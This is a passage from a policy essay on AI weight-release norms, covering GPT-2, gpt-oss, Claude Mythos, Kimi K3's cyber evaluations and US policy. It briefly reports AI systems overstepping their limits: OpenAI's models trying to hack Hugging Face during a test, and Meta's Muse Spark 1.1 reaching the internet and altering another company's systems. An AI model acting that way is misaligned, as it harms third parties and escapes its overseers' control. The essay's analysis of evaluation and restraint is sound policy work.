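| Extensions | Up to 14 days | None, except rarely for hardware | 14 days if the vendor is making progress |

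Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that Project Zero no longer waits after a patch to disclose a flaw, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Anand's experience with React supports this. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the wait to give users time to install the fix. Anthropic also gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero argues that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

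Vendors may not be able to patch flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic, which first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, has been using it and other models to search open-source software for flaws. According to its public tally, by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of these flaws, about one in eight, had been patched. Some of the reports were only days old, so the proportion should rise, but many of these projects depend on a few volunteers. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

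Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change might lead them to fix its reports ahead of more serious ones, or to stop trying. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed its 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If most vendors missed a deadline, it would no longer protect users waiting for a patch, and finders would have to either publish thousands of unfixed flaws or ignore their own rule.

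### Delaying publication and forbidding it

Bernstein could have waited indefinitely for permission to publish Snuffle, whereas someone who reports a software flaw knows roughly when the wait will end and why they have to wait. This makes a delay much easier to accept than a ban, especially in a profession that values openness. A delay also avoids an argument about whether the information is too dangerous ever to publish.

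Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger. While researchers hold back the details of a software flaw, vendors can write a patch, and users who install it are safe from that flaw when the details come out. If a developer held back the weights of a model that was good at hacking, defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws before its release. For a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, there is no equivalent patch. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders would help, but they could take years, and a competitor might publish a similar model first. A norm for such models would probably have to forbid publication for as long as the danger lasted, which is much harder to ask of a developer who believes in open release.

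### The United Nations norms and the Pall Mall Process

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams. States should also encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

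That same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both this attack and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine across the world in June 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Britain and the United States took eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. Sanctions followed, but Russia denied responsibility and did not hand over the officers.

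The United States had not fully followed the spirit of the norms either. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit that the National Security Agency had kept for its own use for years before it leaked. The agency told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only after learning that the exploit was no longer secret.

Governments usually deny such attacks, as Soviet officials denied the anthrax leak. The denials work because outsiders need time to trace an attack and can seldom publish all their evidence. Some conduct also falls just outside the wording, because access alone is not yet damage. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. China denied it. The Russian case suggests that other governments may struggle to punish a powerful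 state even for a breach they can prove.

In February 2024, Britain and France began a narrower effort, the Pall Mall Process, which deals with companies that sell hacking tools and services. It does not seek to ban these products, because police and intelligence agencies in the participating countries want to use some of them. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which 21 countries initially supported. The code includes export controls, oversight of governments' own hacking, and more careful purchasing. Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, had not signed the original declaration.

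The United States had already used stronger measures. In 2021 it put NSO Group on a trade blacklist, which restricted the company's access to American technology. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. Spyware companies depend heavily on government customers, so the states in the Pall Mall Process could enforce much of their code by refusing to buy from companies that ignore it.

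## AI developers' own restraint, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, although AI researchers normally shared their trained models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an idea borrowed from security researchers. It predicted that the AI field would eventually have to settle its own publication norms, as biotechnology and cybersecurity had been debating theirs for years.

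### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would at least limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

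OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions of increasing size, measured in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

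Between releases, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector also caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on. On online forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had gone further. This was weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not yet have it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

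Many academics disliked the decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that specialists in language processing mostly complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. In comments collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open". Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win" for the company, saying that withholding good work made it look more impressive, prevented others from replicating it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

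Other groups soon reproduced GPT-2 anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He gave up less than it seemed, because his model turned out to perform significantly worse than the original, as he explained in *Addendum*. Two master's students at Brown University with no language modelling experience trained their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that a great many people could do the same, and that such models were also the best way to counter machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators, without success. OpenAI complained that it often did not know whom to contact at other laboratories.

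For a few months OpenAI's example influenced other developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, declined to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model. AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator about as large as the models already public. Nobody could have compelled them, and they said openly that they were thinking about misuse, so this is fairly good evidence that a norm was forming. But the restraint did not last, and by November other developers had published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its release schedule mainly to provide a complete test case.

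GPT-2 now looks harmless. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model at about $20. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, concluded that one can be right about a risk and still badly wrong about its timing. He had also become wary of proposals that would make large open models harder to release. The early alarm gave later critics an example to cite whenever a developer called a model too dangerous to publish.

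### Closed products and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI lost some goodwill by withholding GPT-2, but no income, since it had no product to sell. By 2020 it was offering its next model, GPT-3, through a paid service. It never published GPT-3's weights, and it did not publish another language model's weights until 2025. Google and Anthropic also sold access to their best models. Keeping weights private had become normal practice at these companies, but it was also how they made money.

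Developers who tried a middle course between selling access and unrestricted release had trouble keeping control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta intended LLaMA only for approved researchers, but in early 2023 a user of the message board 4chan posted a file-sharing link to the weights, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023).

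In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment, and said the company should have known that the weights would spread. LLaMA would, for example, write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators recognised that open models help researchers and limit the power of a few large firms. They asked whether Meta had any guidelines for deciding that a model should not be public.

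Meta faced no penalty, and in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, this time deliberately. The senators had pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Restraint, which was profitable for OpenAI, would therefore have been expensive for Meta.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. A more international group made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced 16 signatories, including the same four companies, Mistral AI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) asks each company to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable and to publish a framework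 for staying below it. If nothing can bring the risk down far enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Publishing weights is presumably a form of deployment, so this promise should cover it. But the Seoul text contains no separate rule for open release, even though a developer cannot correct a model after publishing it. Its only mention of weights is a request that companies protect unreleased ones from theft. Each company also sets its own risk threshold. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, compared the resulting frameworks and found no consensus on an acceptable level of risk.

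In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar list of commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was among them and that some of the wording closely matches the Seoul text. The signatories agreed to test models before release and to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024, in translation). Unlike the Seoul commitments, this addresses open release directly, but it lets the companies decide what is appropriate. The Chinese list also lacks a promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government wanted to encourage AI. Moonshot AI, which later released Kimi K3, was not among the first signatories.

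The Chinese commitments may matter more than their voluntary status suggests. Singer notes that earlier recommendations from the same alliance became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It kept the clause on open source and added promises to assess how people might abuse models in high-risk fields and to cooperate internationally. One of its sponsors said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

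Meta's framework of February 2025 was more specific, and it mattered more than most because Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* reports that Meta would stop developing a model at "critical" risk, would not release one at "high" risk, and would consider how to release one at "moderate" risk. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* explains that a high-risk model would give someone significant help towards a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, while a critical one would "uniquely enable" it. The word "uniquely" makes the top level hard to reach, because a developer could argue that its model is not critical if a competitor's model can do the same.

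Two months later Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the models against the framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one. Meta may have run the tests and found nothing alarming, but outsiders could not tell.

Companies that keep their weights private made promises that would have required a greater sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The American physicists of 1939 had also agreed to hold back only if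 everyone else did.

In November 2026 the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which more than a thousand people signed, cited the company's dropped commitment to pause as one of their reasons. This suggests that some people in the field saw the pause as an obligation that Anthropic had broken, though their objections did not lead the company to restore the pledge.

| Commitment | Main promise | What it means for publishing weights | Position in late 2026 |
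|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks | No separate rule | Voluntary, with thresholds left to each company |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | To test models and manage their risks | "Appropriate" safety measures | Expanded in July 2025, still voluntary |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | To withhold high-risk models and stop work on critical ones | Applies to open releases | Replaced by a new version in April 2026 |
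| OpenAI's framework, revised 2025 | To have safeguards in place before releasing highly capable models | OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss after harmful retraining | OpenAI may relax it if a rival releases a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | To pause if safeguards fell behind | Little, since Anthropic does not publish its leading models | Unilateral pause dropped in February 2026 |

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

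In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release in July to do more safety tests. Testing the unmodified models would have revealed little about what a determined attacker could do with them, so OpenAI's researchers first retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

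For biology, the researchers gave the model tasks related to creating biological threats, let it search the web, and rewarded it for good answers. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then compared the retrained model with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It added at most slightly to the biological abilities already available from other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it could publish the weights.

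This is close to the test that Casper and colleagues want for every open-weight model. But the developer did the retraining, chose the threshold and made the final decision, although it consulted outside experts. Someone may also find a better way to retrain the model years after its release. The comparison with other open models has the usual weakness of a marginal-risk test, since the next developer can now use gpt-oss as its comparison.

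The tests took some computing power and delayed OpenAI's release by a few weeks. Publishing also lost the company fairly little revenue, since customers who wanted its best models still had to pay for them. The tests would have been better evidence of restraint if the retrained model had crossed the threshold and OpenAI had abandoned a release it wanted to make.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

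In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. It did not put the model on general sale. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the company gave access to a fixed group of companies responsible for critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing and supported it with donations and free use of the model.

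Anthropic limited which customers could use Mythos, a stricter form of structured access, and had never planned to publish the model's weights. The case is still relevant to open release because an open-weight developer might soon build a comparable model and have to decide whether to make available to everyone capabilities that Anthropic had sold to only a few customers.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public. If its filters flagged a question about hacking, biology or chemistry as risky, an older model answered instead. Three days later, after Amazon had told the White House of a way around the safeguards, the American government imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew them until the start of July. Neither the filters nor the withdrawal would have worked if the weights had already been public.

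Anthropic must have lost sales during the about two months it held Mythos back, but the loss was smaller than it looks. The preview cost five times as much as Opus, the company's previous top model, and a model so expensive to run might have reached few customers at first anyway. The restriction also gave Anthropic a great deal of publicity. The safeguards in Fable 5 protected the company's business too. One was against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. At first, this safeguard switched users to the older model without warning them. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

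Even so, Anthropic turned away paying customers because of a danger it could describe concretely. Mythos is therefore a better example of costly restraint than GPT-2, which OpenAI had no plans to sell.

Other laboratories have also limited access to their strongest models. OpenAI did so at first with GPT-5.6, and in late October Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. These limits are ambiguous evidence of a norm, because OpenAI was acting at the American government's request and any company short of computing power might launch a model this way.

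Some critics of the Mythos restriction accepted part of the case for it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had already raised false alarms about open weights after GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimated that running a model on the scale of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. But he found the threat to computer systems much more tangible than the earlier fears. He wrote that publishing a text model above some level of hacking ability might be "morally grey", and he called it a blessing that open models usually take 6 to 18 months to catch up. The Stimson Center article argues that restriction concentrates power, but it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of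 its kind.

A norm of delay therefore has some support among people who would oppose a ban. But defenders have been slow to use the time, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in early November.

### Meta's closed model and its return to open weights

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with the Llama models. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a new safety framework and described it as significantly more rigorous than the 2025 version. Together, the announcements could give the impression that the main American advocate of open weights had accepted the case for caution.

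The commercial explanation is more convincing. Llama's reception had been middling, and *Life After Llama* describes Meta as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg also promised at the time that the Muse family would include open models.

In August Meta returned to open weights. It published a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg published a long essay that set Meta apart from its closed competitors. If Meta had closed its models because of a norm, it would probably have explained why it was now safe to open them again. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) does not settle whether it was safe, because it judged the original model acceptable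 for use in Meta's own app, with safeguards that Meta controlled. Anyone who downloads the weights of a later version can run it without such safeguards.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

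A shared limit would deal with the objection that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, since no company would be stopping alone. The leading laboratories would also give up far more than they do by keeping their weights private, because they would have to delay the models they most want to sell. The proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give up anything, and a limit that also held back its competitors could benefit the company.

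The two suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its successes and may add abilities that perplexity does not measure.

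The proposal concerns how capable a model may become, whether or not anyone publishes it. A measure of general ability would also be a poor guide for a norm on open release, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in what they know about viruses or software flaws. Outsiders can measure an open-weight model's perplexity only after they have the weights, which is too late for a limit to prevent the release.

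## Kimi K3 and the American response

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it met that date. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, about six times the usual upper limit for a leading model in 2023.

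American officials worried that K3 might help people break into computer systems, and that American companies would want to use a cheap Chinese product. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then the government has acted mainly on the second worry. Any rule about dangerous open models now depends on Congress, which has not passed one.

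### The British and American tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment covers only hacking and does not examine how much K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

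One of the two tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The evaluators give the model a known flaw and score how far it gets, from making the program crash to making it run an attacker's own code. The test measures skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

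The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
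| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is still worrying if an attacker can afford to keep trying, and AISI has put the cost of a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46. But failed attempts on a real network would set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for triggering an alert, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The institutes concluded that K3, once inside, could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself.

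The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with filters switched off to measure their full ability. Customers cannot switch off those filters, while K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. A criminal choosing between K3 and an American model would therefore have found a smaller difference than the scores suggest. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for hacking, but the institutes did not report doing the same with K3, so someone with the weights might get more out of it than they did.

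White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so any copied answers would have contained little on the subject. If that is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch, so copying it probably explains only part of what K3 can do.

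AISI had already estimated how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. For each of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it looked for an older closed model with similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. K3 had not matched them three months later. For general ability, a Mozilla report from September estimated a gap of just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

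### American policy before K3

In 2024 NTIA had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It recommended collecting evidence and building the capacity to respond if a model proved too dangerous. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives arguments for and against restriction. A restriction could make biological weapons harder to design, but it would hamper safety research and might push developers abroad. It would also do little to reduce the risk unless other countries with capable developers adopted it too. Some commenters, drawing on Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights.

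The Commerce Department's short-lived rule of January 2025 also did not restrict published weights. That July, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", as Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reported. Official policy was therefore to encourage open weights when K3 appeared.

K3 exposed a weakness in NTIA's advice. Monitoring worked, since CAISI had results before the weights were public. But the American government had not decided what results would make a model too dangerous to release, and it had no authority over a company in Beijing.

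The US government had much more power over American companies. In June President Trump signed an executive order, partly in response to Anthropic's warning about Mythos, that set up a voluntary programme for developers to submit their most advanced models for review. The same month the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that kept Fable 5 and Mythos off the market for nearly three weeks. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, received clearance for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising government approval for the release of frontier models. Officials could restrict these models because the developers were American and still controlled every copy.

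### The proposed bans and the industry's letter

Before K3 came out, Congress was already considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, an April bill that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly distil American models and to consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* named Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax as possible targets. After the launch, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips, and some officials considered restricting open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a general ban.

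Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published an open letter against such restrictions on 24 July. In the text, given in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a prohibition. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that many outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. They thought it riskier to depend on a few closed models, which can also fail or be breached. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for its abuse.

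An incident that same week gave the defenders' argument some support. OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off. This is only one case, though, and it comes from hacking, the field where broad access helps defenders most.

The signatories also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services, and many of the other companies want to depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic. DoorDash, a food delivery company that signed, uses Chinese models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three most prominent absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, stood to gain most from a crackdown.

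OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Signing required little of them, but the speed resembles the norm cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, and the companies were under pressure to defend openness. Anyone who wants American companies to treat some open releases as irresponsible has to overcome that pressure.

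OpenAI's signature is hard to accept as sincere because The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices threatened the two companies' sales. Anthropic denied that it had ever sought a ban on open weights. The report and the denial could both be accurate if the companies lobbied for controls on chips or distillation, which would hold back Chinese developers without banning anyone from publishing model weights.

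### Anthropic's case for testing without a ban

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not prevent this, because a government could do it with a secret model. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He said open weights could make this worse, but the ban would not stop the attackers, who were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

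Anthropic proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted to use tests to determine how risky open models are. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

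The argument against an origin-based ban is sound with respect to misuse, because an American company that stops using K3 does not remove it from anyone else's computer. Compulsory testing would achieve little unless someone could block a model that failed. For open-weight models, such blocking would amount to a ban on publication above a capability threshold, though not a ban on all open weights.

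All three measures would suit Anthropic's business. Two would slow its cheaper competitors, and the third, testing, would impose on them some of the costs that Anthropic already bears, though it would bind Anthropic too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were genuine but that the companies were also commercially vulnerable.

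Anthropic's conduct in Washington has been less consistent than the statement. In October *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said it would revise the draft. On 30 November Amodei published a new outline in which independent testers would assess models and the government could block unsafe ones.

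### The August decision to exempt open weights

On 4 August White House officials told the leading American AI companies that the government would not test open-weight models under the framework that followed from the June order. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called this a setback for Amodei. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say, but it was unclear whether the framework would include it.

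The exemption is backwards, because open-weight models need the test more than closed ones do. The last chance to act on the result is before the weights are published. A practical explanation is that the programme is voluntary and Chinese developers have little reason to take part. But the exemption also seems to cover American open models, whose developers the government could easily reach.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during security testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the next version, 1.2, from review just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

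He also answers two common objections. One is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, which is true but understates the difference between open and closed models. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The other objection is that a ban on a published model would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy points out that most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This is fairly convincing for a model as large as K3, which few people could run at home, but much less so for small models. Foreign hosts would also remain beyond the reach of American law,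 so MacCarthy thinks the United States would need China's cooperation. He wanted Washington to make safety testing a condition of access to the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. In his view, the August decision gave up that incentive and got nothing in return.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Meta and Nvidia publish open weights, so the audits might cover some American open models, but AP lists no Chinese developer among the signatories.

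### Chinese origin and dangerous capability

A rule based on a model's country of origin does not restrict a dangerous American model, and a rule based on capability would not restrict most Chinese models. The American measures divide between these two types as follows.

| Measure | What brings a model under it | American open-weight models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of DeepSeek | Its developer | Not affected | In force in federal civilian agencies |
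| House committees' recommendations | Chinese origin | Would get public support | Recommended in November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Improper copying by Chinese or Russian entities | Not affected | Proposed in April |
| Government testing framework | Advanced capability | Exempt | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Scale of training, with emergency powers over catastrophic risks | No separate rule | Under revision |
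| MONITOR Act | Advanced capability | No separate rule known | Before the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier capability | No separate rule known | Discussion draft |

The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek became public in October. On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed much broader restrictions. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they wanted all Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

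These models are already in wide use. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August, 60 per cent of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor, which had built a product on an earlier Kimi model, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

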